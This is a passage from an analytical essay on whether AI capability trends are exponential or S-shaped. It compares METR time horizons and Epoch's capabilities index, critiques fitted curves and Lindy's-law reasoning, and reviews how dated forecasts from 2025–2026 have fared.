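The table shows both time horizons and ECI values. Most time horizons come from METR's January 2026 release (METR, 2026), but those for o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The ECI values come from Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (95 per cent interval) | ECI |
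|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) | 125.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5–6 minutes (3–12) | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | 142.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes (32–106) | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes (74–201) | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes (117–480) | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes (170–729) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (5–66 hours) | – |
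| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

METR calculated doubling times over three periods, using both its old suite of 170 tasks and the new one of 228.

| Models released | Old suite | Doublings a year | New suite | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 | 196 days | 1.9 |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 2.2 | 131 days | 2.8 |
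| From 2024 | 109 days | 3.4 | 89 days | 4.1 |

The periods overlap, so the rate for 2019 onwards includes the fast growth after 2024. The top row also mixes estimates from the old and new task suites, because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of running those models on the new tasks.

Changing the tasks changed how fast the time horizon appeared to grow between the same two models. On the old suite, GPT-4's horizon was 5.4 minutes and GPT-5's was 138 minutes, or one doubling every 6.2 months. On the new suite, they are 3.5 and 214 minutes, or one doubling every 4.9 months. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It considers the new suite better overall, but acknowledges that it chose the tasks without rigid criteria. A correction in March 2026 lowered Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 minutes to 293.

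Epoch found that the best ECI score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the index gained 17 points in 13 months, close to the rate since April 2024. The ECI also agrees with the 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of this horizon, so 15 points a year would be three doublings, or one every four months.

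Some evidence from late 2026 suggests that growth has sped up again. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported in November that the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes two reservations. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. The blogger thezvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could support a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

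### A slow year after GPT-4

Some forum commentators have argued that models without reasoning training reached a plateau after GPT-4. Their main evidence is that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released 14 months later, had only a slightly longer horizon. At the long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes would have grown to about 16 minutes by then. METR measured five or six minutes for GPT-4o, and the upper end of its interval was 12. The horizon therefore grew by about half to three quarters of a doubling, compared with the expected 2.2 doublings.

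GPT-4o may not be the right model to use. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month later, and at least one critic of METR's chart considers it obviously more capable than GPT-4, yet METR's intervals for those two models overlap substantially. Measurements too imprecise to separate them can't show whether the frontier stood still for a year. GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model released in February 2025 that does not reason at length before answering, is also hard to interpret. One commentator put its horizon at 30 to 40 minutes, which on the old suite implies a doubling every eight to ten months since GPT-4. That would be slow growth rather than a plateau. But the same commentator noted that OpenAI trained it partly on written-out reasoning, so its result may partly reflect the new paradigm.

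*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tried to separate gains due to written reasoning from gains in what models can do without it, by preventing models from writing out their reasoning. On a set of 43 benchmarks, models such as GPT-5.5 could answer about half of the questions that take a person about three minutes. This time horizon, the length of task that models complete half the time, has doubled about once a year since 2019. The questions differ from METR's tasks, so the three minutes can't be compared directly with METR's hours. But the doubling is slower than in METR's measurements, which suggests that letting models reason accounts for a good part of the recent growth, and that the ability to answer without reasoning kept improving too.

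OpenAI later released a more direct measure of the old paradigm, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then a large improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. On that reading, most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came from reasoning and other training after pretraining.

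This is the best evidence so far that one AI paradigm sustained progress while another stalled. It also shows that anyone who declared pretraining finished in 2025 would have been wrong within months. Sood and Tellis found the same pattern in older technologies, with long flat stretches followed by leaps. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into units, which can shift the loss. It also concedes that its sample of unseen text was small. thezvi doubts that measurement problems explain the shape but does not rule it out.

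If there was a gap in the time horizon, it had closed by o1. Starting from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, a doubling every 196 days gives about 33 minutes by December 2024, and o1 reached about 40. The metric would then have spent one to two years below the required slope before returning to the old line. That is much longer than Alexander's few months, but the return to the line satisfies even the strongest reading of the thesis. However, this result depends on starting the line at GPT-4, which may have been ahead of the trend, and METR calculated the 196-day slope partly from models released after the gap.

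### The picture at 80 per cent reliability

The slowdown looks clearer when the measure requires models to succeed 80% of the time rather than 50%. One reader of *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January 2026 release, thought the 80% horizon stagnated after GPT-4, rose rapidly as companies scaled up reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for correct answers, and the basis of reasoning training), and returned to its earlier slope after o3, though it stayed above the old trend line. Another reader replied that the 50% horizon showed no such slowdown after o3, and wanted estimates for more models before drawing a conclusion.

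A plateau, a steep rise and a second slowing would be two S-curves in a row, and the second slowing would be an early sign that reasoning training was levelling off too. But the 80% horizon is weak evidence for this. According to METR's list of the measure's limitations, written by a main author of the original paper, the 80% horizon started as something of an afterthought and isn't fully independent of the 50% figure. The formula has only two parameters for each model, so results on hard tasks also change the estimate for easy ones. Oddly, if Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every short task it failed, its 50% horizon would be about a quarter shorter, because the curve would be steeper.

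In the talk *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (2025), Ududec, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, considered why the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate over the long run, even though 80% reliability seems much harder to achieve. Ududec treated a long task as a chain of steps that must all go well. In the simplest case, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps and an 80% chance of completing 22. If its error rate halves, both numbers of steps double. Because the two horizons would grow together in this way, their agreement over the long run does not confirm either trend.

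Ududec also found that some groups of models shared errors that METR's formula didn't explain. The talk did not identify the groups. If reasoning models were one of them, a single number would be a doubtful way to compare models from before and after the move to reasoning training.

### One bend or a steady curve

A published comparison of trend lines supports an acceleration in early 2024. Its author fitted several trend lines to the logarithm of the horizons of models that had set a new record on METR's chart, then compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion, which favors a close fit but penalizes each extra parameter. A smoothly steepening curve fitted much better than a straight line, and two straight lines joined at a bend fitted best. A computer search placed the bend in March 2024 for the 50% horizon and in April 2024 for the 80% horizon.

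The penalty doesn't fully settle the matter, because it assumes independent errors and METR's models all attempt the same tasks. Searching over every possible bend also gives the fit more freedom than one ordinary parameter would. The agreement between March and April is weaker evidence than it looks, because both horizons come from the same runs. There is fairly good evidence that growth was faster after 2024 than before, but much weaker evidence on whether the growth rate changed once and then held steady or has been rising throughout. Those two possibilities would lead to very different forecasts.

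The bend in both METR's data and Epoch's comes several months before OpenAI previewed o1. Pretrained models may already have been improving faster, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests. The early date could also be an artifact of fitting the data with two lines that have to meet. If reasoning models arrived in the autumn with a sudden jump, the best fit could place the bend before the jump. So the date of the bend doesn't show what caused the acceleration.

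METR still uses a single exponential for its headline trend. It found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than straight-line or hyperbolic growth. It rejects an S-curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing and early data isn't enough to estimate a ceiling.

### Two metrics built after the change

METR first published its time horizons in March 2025, six months after OpenAI previewed o1. The ECI also dates from 2025. Both groups therefore already knew that reasoning models existed and performed well when they designed their metrics, and they calculated the values for earlier models afterwards. Nobody could have used either metric in a 2023 bet about what would follow GPT-4.

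The designers need not have chosen their methods to produce a smooth line. METR needed tasks that could measure both GPT-2 and the models of 2025, and any such set would have shown a large rise. But researchers found the series to be continuous across the change of paradigm only in retrospect, and the experiments on flexible analysis give reason to discount a pattern found this way. A designer in 2022 might have picked a test of text prediction, and on OpenAI's figures, scores on it would have stayed flat for almost three years.

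Models released since March 2025 provide a proper test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model in METR's original analysis, had a 60-minute horizon on the later suite. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, the original headline figure, it would have reached about 146 minutes by Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later. METR measured 320 minutes, and the lower end of its interval was 170, so the seven-month trend was too slow. In its original report, METR suggested that the horizon might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but it based this on only six models. Doubling every four months would have given about 285 minutes, well inside the interval.

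That result is evidence for continued exponential growth, since the test could have shown a slowdown and didn't. But every record-setting model in the test used reasoning training, so the result shows only that one paradigm kept improving for another nine months. To test whether a new paradigm takes over in time, the metric would have to be in use before the current paradigm levels off and still be in use when its successor arrives.

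### The argument that capability has no good y-axis

Critics in 2026 made the more basic objection that none of these scales measures capability in equal units. One degree Celsius is the same change in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody can show that going from 125 to 130 on the ECI is the same improvement as going from 160 to 165. The index treats them as equal because Epoch assumed a logistic curve, and other curves can fit the scores about as well.

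The same progress can look steady or explosive depending on the scale used to measure it. On METR's suite, solving another six percentage points of the tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. Models that solve 50, 56, 62 and 68 per cent of the tasks might therefore have horizons of one, two, four and eight hours. The percentages rise linearly, while the horizons grow exponentially. In Ududec's chain of steps, the error rate on each step would halve from one model to the next, from 1 per cent to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. None of these three measures is obviously the true scale of capability.

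Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes after METR's correction, and Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, has one of 719 minutes. That increase is 1.3 doublings, or about five months of progress at the usual rate. Taking the minutes literally as a measure of capability leads to an odd result, because the 426-minute gain from this single update would then be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

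The exponential growth in models' time horizons may partly reflect how long people take to solve problems. Studies of human test-takers find that as problems get harder, the time needed tends to multiply rather than rise by equal amounts. A doctoral student may solve in an hour an exam question that would take a keen amateur weeks of study, but few would say the student is hundreds of times as intelligent. If time and difficulty are related this way, a model that improves by equal steps of difficulty will have a time horizon that grows exponentially.

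The critics also argue that the 2024 acceleration may be an artefact. If a model's ability rises steadily, its scores will rise faster on tests with high discrimination than on tests with low discrimination. If the harder tests happen to be more discriminating, progress will seem to speed up as models move on to them. METR's easiest tasks make up about a quarter of its suite, and progress appears to accelerate just as models move past them. In the ECI, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as discriminating as older ones, and many of them test the mathematics and coding at which reasoning models do best.

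This account fits the data but is far from proven. It implies that a single fixed test should show no acceleration. Epoch found none on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, but did find acceleration in a set of mathematics benchmarks and in a separate analysis of time horizons. The account does show that the two metrics could share the same distortion, so their agreement about 2024 shouldn't count as two independent confirmations.

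Nguyen and Fithian found another distortion in almost exactly the range that matters here. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI directly from 26 models' results. Difficulty rose steadily with the time the task takes humans, except between about two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. By their estimates, raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

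GPT-4 and GPT-4o both fall inside that range, and o1 lies just beyond it. Horizons in that range should lengthen with very little real improvement, so if GPT-4o gained only a few minutes over GPT-4 in 14 months, its underlying ability improved even less than the horizons suggest. By the same reasoning, the improvement from GPT-4o to o1 was smaller than it looks. Neither conclusion is secure, because a small error in estimating a model's ability in this range produces a large error in its horizon. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential growth.

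In a test of the stacked S-curve thesis, the choice of scale matters more if progress slows than if it stops. If models stop improving altogether, every scale that ranks them in the right order will go flat. If they improve at half the old rate, a different scale could make the slowdown disappear or look worse. It is therefore safer to count only near-standstills as a gap than to count any slope below the old average. The parties can still choose the stricter rule if they accept that it is a bet on one metric rather than on capability in general.

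### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

METR acknowledges substantial limitations in its individual estimates. The error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and they are wider for recent models. Time horizons on visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. The tasks are also tidier than real work because METR has to mark them automatically. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are so contrived, and the human sample so small and biased, that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50 per cent success rate is a poor measure of reliability, and notes that Mythos was close to trend on the ECI despite its striking time horizon.

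Many of these errors shift the line up or down without changing its slope. If METR's professionals were all twice as slow as they should have been, every horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would be the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with several assumptions about how long tasks take humans. Individual horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent.

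Errors in the human task times distort the slope only if they grow or shrink with task length. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, they would have finished sooner than others would have, making long tasks look shorter and the growth in horizons look slower than it was. Human timings are also scarcest for the longest tasks. METR had them for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and it acknowledges in its list of limitations that it may therefore have misjudged the acceleration of 2025.

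When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The fit needs both tasks that a model passes and tasks that it fails, and too few tasks remained that the model failed. Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to this limit. Its interval of five to 66 hours covers almost four doublings, or well over a year of progress at the recent rate. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

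METR has since extended its task suite, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include more open-ended ones and some that would take people far longer than any in the old suite. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that needs judgement, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful.

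### The same agents on real research

AI companies' internal figures show that measures of capability depend heavily on the reliability a test demands. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracked how often the company's coding agents completed its researchers' own tasks. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13 to 35 per cent on those needing four to eight hours.

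One can draw a METR-style curve through the two figures for each month, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the bands.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 19 months |

These are rough estimates, because two points fix a two-parameter curve exactly and the 80% values lie far outside the bands that OpenAI measured. They agree with Naam, who puts the 80% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks at an adjusted 16 minutes and says it grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. He gives nine minutes for Google. Naam estimates that horizons derived from the benchmark are more than 30 times longer than these, partly because people who know a project well finish tasks much faster than METR's outsiders do.

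These data on the same agents over the same seven months could support a proponent's claim of a doubling every five months or a sceptic's claim of one every 19 months, depending on the required success rate. The definition of the tracked metric should therefore include that rate.

### What each metric could decide

On the January 2026 version of METR's time horizon measure, software ability kept doubling up to a horizon of about 16 hours. The measure can't show whether later models continued the trend, because the chart would look much the same if progress had stopped in May 2026 or if horizons had since grown tenfold. The November suite can replace it, but METR would have to run older models on the new suite too, so that a change of tasks isn't mistaken for a change of slope.

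Even below its limit, the time horizon is too noisy to detect a short gap in progress. An error of a factor of two equals one doubling, or four months of progress at the recent rate. If two models' errors are independent, the comparison between them has an error of about 1.4 doublings, so progress would have to stop for about six months before the lost growth exceeded the error. The errors are partly shared, which makes comparisons more accurate, but companies release frontier models at irregular intervals and METR doesn't evaluate all of them. A gap of the length Alexander expects could therefore go undetected.

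The ECI combines many kinds of benchmark and has no fixed upper limit as long as researchers keep writing harder ones. It is therefore better suited to a test lasting several years, such as one that requires the index to rise by a set number of points a year. Its weakness is that the benchmarks change along with the models. Epoch recalculates the whole index as results come in, so an older model's score can move slightly, as o1's did from 142.3 to 142.7 between two editions. If the index slowed to half its usual rate of growth, a proponent could reasonably ask whether the newest benchmarks were worse at telling models apart than earlier ones. The parties could guard against this by also tracking a fixed group of benchmarks that is still far from saturated.

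Neither metric can show which paradigm caused a rise, because both measure only what the finished model can do. Telling the paradigms apart would require something like OpenAI's pretraining loss alongside a measure of how much reasoning adds.

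## Forecasts that carried a date or a number, and how they have fared

Several forecasters have put dates or numbers on their predictions that AI progress will level off or continue. Most of them used METR's time horizon, so their forecasts became hard to check in May 2026, when the best models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's original chart ended that month with Claude Mythos. Some of the earlier forecasts had clearly succeeded or failed by then.

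### An S-curve published in February 2026

The most exact forecast of a plateau came from Ge and colleagues, who also proved the theorem about multiplying a fixed number of S-curves. They fitted a single S-curve to METR's scores for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They also fitted a product of two S-curves, which put the inflection point for the base model at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026.

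On this scale, the inflection point is when the horizon gains the most minutes per month. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, listed METR's scores from that summer as 92 minutes for o3, 110 for Grok 4 and 137 for GPT-5. The record therefore rose by about 12 minutes a month between April and August 2025, and on the single S-curve it should never have risen much faster. By the same scores, the horizon was about 100 minutes in June 2025. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so this one would level off at roughly 200 minutes.

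Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that level, scoring about 290 minutes on the old task suite. METR added it to its chart in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, but Ge and colleagues' data stopped one model earlier. The uncertainty range for the score included 200 minutes, so this result alone did not refute the curve.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, exceeded the ceiling. On 20 February, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval starting at 5.3 hours. Part of the increase came from METR's new task suite, which had raised GPT-5's score by 55 per cent. But raising the ceiling by the same percentage brings it to only about 5.2 hours, just below the bottom of the interval. The record had grown by more than 140 minutes a month since Opus 4.5. Claude Mythos Preview then reached 16 hours or more, almost five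 times the original ceiling.

The version with two S-curves stayed accurate for longer. Its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flatten. A line that starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes and doubles every seven months reaches about four and a half hours by 6 June 2026. After that date the reasoning curve can at most double and the base curve has little growth left, so this version implies a ceiling of around ten hours. Mythos exceeded that ceiling before the predicted inflection point. The margin is smaller than it looks, because METR's change of tasks could explain much of it and the Mythos score is at the limit of what METR could measure. Still, both this curve and the seven-month exponential were too low by the spring of 2026, and only the exponential could have caught up later.

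### Why errors of 27 and 340 cannot be compared

In February the S-curve had seemed to fit much better than the exponential. Ge and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 27 squared minutes for the single S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, so the typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes.

METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, where a prediction that is 20 per cent too low counts the same for every model. In minutes, the same prediction misses by one for a model with a five-minute horizon and by 30 for a model with a 150-minute horizon. Squaring makes the second miss count 900 times as much as the first, so the comparison depended almost entirely on how well each curve matched the newest few models. Ge and colleagues had chosen their S-curve to minimize this squared error in minutes, whereas METR had minimized error on the logarithmic scale.

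Scoring both curves on the logarithmic scale would have been unfair in the other direction. A rough reconstruction of the S-curve from METR's old scores puts GPT-4's horizon at less than half a minute, while METR had measured 5.4 minutes. The error is about five minutes on the raw scale, which is no worse than average for this curve, but it is a factor of more than ten on the logarithmic scale.

The error scores in this comparison are weak evidence about the shape of progress. Ge and colleagues also tried a version of their two-part model in which both parts grow exponentially. Its error was 2,875, about eight times that of METR's simple exponential, which is the same model with the contribution of reasoning set to zero. If both curves were fitted to the same data by minimizing the same error, the more flexible one could not fit worse than its own special case, so the difference must come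 from how they were fitted.

Ge and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They called the comparison "not fair" and said that their models had more parameters than METR's and that they had tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They also wrote that they aimed only to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to establish a rigorous forecast, and that continued exponential growth was plausible. The conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, kept that caveat but had a firmer subtitle.

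The caveat is a good reason not to hold the failure against their judgement, but the curve was still wrong about both its date and its implied ceiling. Their broader point has held up better. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a separate reanalysis that allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, reaches a similar conclusion about the data and argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by a factor of about ten.

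Ge and colleagues predicted a plateau unless significant breakthroughs occurred, but they did not say in advance what would count as one. A defender could now say that some unannounced breakthrough produced Opus 4.6 and Mythos. The stacked S-curve thesis has a similar escape clause.

### Solar panels and birth rates

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander puts the Wharton fit first in a list of premature predictions that a trend would level off. The second entry is the solar power forecasts in the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook*. Year after year, they showed new installations levelling off, but installations kept growing. The third is the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline flattening out from the date of the projection. Alexander acknowledges that the decline may have stopped in South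 Korea in 2025, though it was continuing in Colombia and Chile.

These forecasts show how easily a forecaster who knows that a trend must eventually bend, but not when, can mistakenly predict that it will bend now. Repeating the forecast every year produces a long series of errors in the same direction.

Alexander's examples are weaker evidence about how often trends continue, because he chose them as forecasts that failed. A list of forecasts that extrapolated a trend for too long would include the physicists' line for accelerator energy and Kurzweil's yearly doubling of computer power per dollar. In the solar case, the agency also presents its scenarios as consequences of particular policies, not as predictions.

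The two cases also don't involve a succession of paradigms. Nearly all solar panels still use crystalline silicon, the material used in the first practical cells in the 1950s, and manufacturers made them cheaper through scale and many small improvements. Solar power shows that one technology can keep improving for much longer than experts expect, but not how quickly a replacement would have come if silicon had reached its limit.

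### Where the 22 per cent comes from

Treating AI as a complete mystery, Alexander gives a 22 per cent chance that its trend will end within two years. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he gives a 25 per cent chance of a new paradigm within three to five years. Both figures come from Lindy's law.

The derivation assumes that an observer comes across a process at a random moment in its life. If the process lasts T years in total and is t years old, the fraction t/T is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The process will last more than s further years if T is greater than t + s, which is the same as saying that t/T is less than t/(t + s). So

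chance of lasting more than s further years = t / (t + s),

and the chance of ending within s years is s/(t + s). Setting either to one half gives s = t, which is why the median remaining life equals the present age. (Alexander also calls this the average, but the average of this distribution is infinite.) The first row below is his figure, and the other two apply the same formula to cases he does not discuss.

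| Event | Age, t | Period, s | Chance within the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI trend ends, counting from 2019 | 7 years | 2 years | 22 per cent |
| The AI trend ends, counting from the acceleration of March 2024 | 2.2 years | 2 years | 48 per cent |
| An advance as large as the transformer arrives | 9 years | 6 months | 5 per cent |

The second row matters because Alexander's rule uses the time since a trend last changed shape. In both METR's and Epoch's data, the AI trend last changed shape in early 2024. When he wrote, the trend had been doubling every four months for only about two years, so under his rule, that pace had an almost even chance of ending within the next two years.

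Growth nearly doubled in speed in 2024. He could call that a detail in one longer trend, but then he would have to say how large a slowdown would end the trend. The direction of the change also matters. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of about 1.9. Read literally, that would already count as a change of shape, though surely not the kind sceptics have in mind.

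### Whether Lindy's law suits a striking trend

Alexander explains the rule with a geyser. A passer-by who reads that it last erupted ten minutes ago should expect another eruption fairly soon. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the passer-by should not expect one in the next hour. The reasoning assumes that the passer-by arrived at a random time.

METR published its chart of the AI trend in March 2025, six years after the start of the series, when models had become good enough to make the rise worth plotting. People therefore did not start discussing the trend at a random time. As a simple case, suppose people notice a trend only in the second half of its life. The fraction t/T is then equally likely to be anything between one half and 1, and the chance of lasting more than s further years falls to 2t/(t + s) − 1. For a trend seven years old, the chance of ending within two years rises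 from 22 to 44 per cent, and the median remaining life falls from seven years to two years and four months.

The bias could also go the other way. If people notice a trend only in the first half of its life, a trend noticed at seven years old is certain to last at least another seven. Attention may also lengthen a trend, since investors put money into whatever is growing. Some researchers were extrapolating language models by 2020, long before METR's chart, so it isn't obvious which case applies. The 22 per cent therefore depends on one assumption about when people notice trends, and other reasonable assumptions can at least double it.

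In 1983 the exponential growth in accelerator energy was 53 years old, so under Lindy's law it had only a 12 per cent chance of ending by 1990, roughly when it did end. Panofsky, who knew what the machines cost, expected room for only a few more machines. One unlikely outcome doesn't refute Lindy's law, but a forecaster who knew the costs had no reason to use a rule that ignores them. Alexander agrees that understanding the process is better, and offers Lindy's law only to people who reject all the detailed models.

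### A few months or nine years

Alexander's most testable claim, also in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, is that a wall in scaling would cause only "a few months of confusion". The claim has not been tested yet, because no wall is visible in the indexes that still work. Epoch estimates that the ECI has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has grown by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

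The claim is hard to reconcile with his use of Lindy's law in the same essay. If language models stop improving and the remedy has to be an advance as large as the transformer, the law implies that a delay of only a few months would be surprising. The remedy would have a 5 per cent chance of arriving within six months and a 50 per cent chance of taking more than nine years.

Alexander's estimate of a few months is compatible with the Lindy's law estimate if the next paradigm already exists. Lindy's law estimates the wait for an invention, while Alexander's few months cover only the time laboratories need to choose an existing invention and scale it up. His forecast therefore depends on whether one of the existing proposals works. He gives no evidence about any particular proposal, and the accelerator physicists had plenty of proposals too. A reader who thinks there is an even chance that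 a suitable idea already exists should expect a delay of months in half of all cases and of many years in a good part of the rest.

### Forecasts of task length

Forecasts of METR's horizon are easier to check. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. A horizon that started at one hour in early 2025 and doubled every seven months would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in the middle of 2029. Mythos reached a 16-hour horizon more than a year ahead of that schedule. If the horizon then doubles every four months, it would reach a month in mid-2027, although people could disagree about how many tasks count as "many software tasks".

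*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast Cotra made on 14 January 2026, shortly before Opus 4.6 appeared, when the record was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 because recent growth might have been faster. She put a 20 per cent chance on less than about 15 hours and 20 per cent on more than about 40.

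Seven weeks later she thought this was much too low. She did not take the 12-hour score for Opus 4.6 literally, but the suite contained 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. She now guessed, also on Planned Obsolescence, that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could measure it.

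Nobody has used the original tasks to measure how long a task the best available models can complete. Naam reports an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's capability index to infer that they could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that is right, the outcome by November was within Cotra's original range and well below her corrected forecast. However, the estimate extrapolates from one index to another, so it isn't conclusive.

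Cotra also gave a reason the metric might grow faster even without new paradigms. People can rarely divide a one-hour debugging job among several workers, but they can usually divide a month-long project into smaller tasks. A model that handles 80-hour tasks reliably might therefore manage much longer ones by splitting them up. The time one person needs would then stop being a good measure of difficulty just as models reached the longest tasks. A forecaster who relies on time horizons longer than a few days should say in advance whether such a jump would count as progress.

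### AI 2027 on four scales

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, included forecasts of faster-than-exponential growth. In the thread that tdo started, one commenter noted that it projected an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had managed only 25 minutes in August. The commenter could not see how any model would close the gap that year. Another pointed out that the scenario required a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a set of software problems, by the end of that August, when the best score was about 75%.

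Those misses now look like weaker evidence against the scenario than they first did. Naam's version of METR's chart puts Mythos at an 80% horizon of four hours on METR's newer tasks in early 2026, only a few months later than the scenario forecast. The scenario also forecast that by November 2026 models would complete tasks that take several months, far beyond Todd's estimate. Naam calculates that the scenario was more than a hundred times too high for real research work inside AI companies.

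thezvi draws the opposite conclusion from another measure. METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before put the company several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3, though it covers all causes of the acceleration and not only the use of AI.

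The same scenario was therefore late on a benchmark, slightly late and then probably very late on task length, and early on research speed, so someone could praise or dismiss it by choosing which measure to cite. Its authors have since revised their forecasts.

### Slower growth from 2027

Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth in time horizons would slow during 2026 and 2027, returning fully to the seven-month doubling in 2027. It argued that reinforcement learning had grown so fast partly because it started from a small share of computing budgets, and that once it made up a large share, companies could no longer multiply it tenfold without multiplying their total spending.

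The author expected reasoning training to lift models above the old trend line once, after which progress would return to its earlier rate. Two years of doubling every three and a half months would leave horizons about ten times longer than seven-month doublings would have, and that lead would remain after the slowdown.

Toby Ord also expects appreciable slowing from 2027. He argues that much of the recent gain came from giving models more computing power for each answer, which companies can't keep multiplying cheaply. Ord doesn't specify how large the slowdown must be, so it's unclear whether a fall from 15 ECI points a year to 13 would count.

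Neither forecast has reached its date. The ECI shows no slowing so far. Kinniment and colleagues titled METR's November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. In its report on Anthropic, METR said it had seen no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. According to Infobae, METR added that its view of those obstacles had changed several times during the investigation and that it wasn't confident in the conclusion.

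### What a shortage of computing power would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much progress would slow if companies stopped expanding their computing power so quickly. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also require compute. If both kinds of compute grow together, then

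growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of compute,

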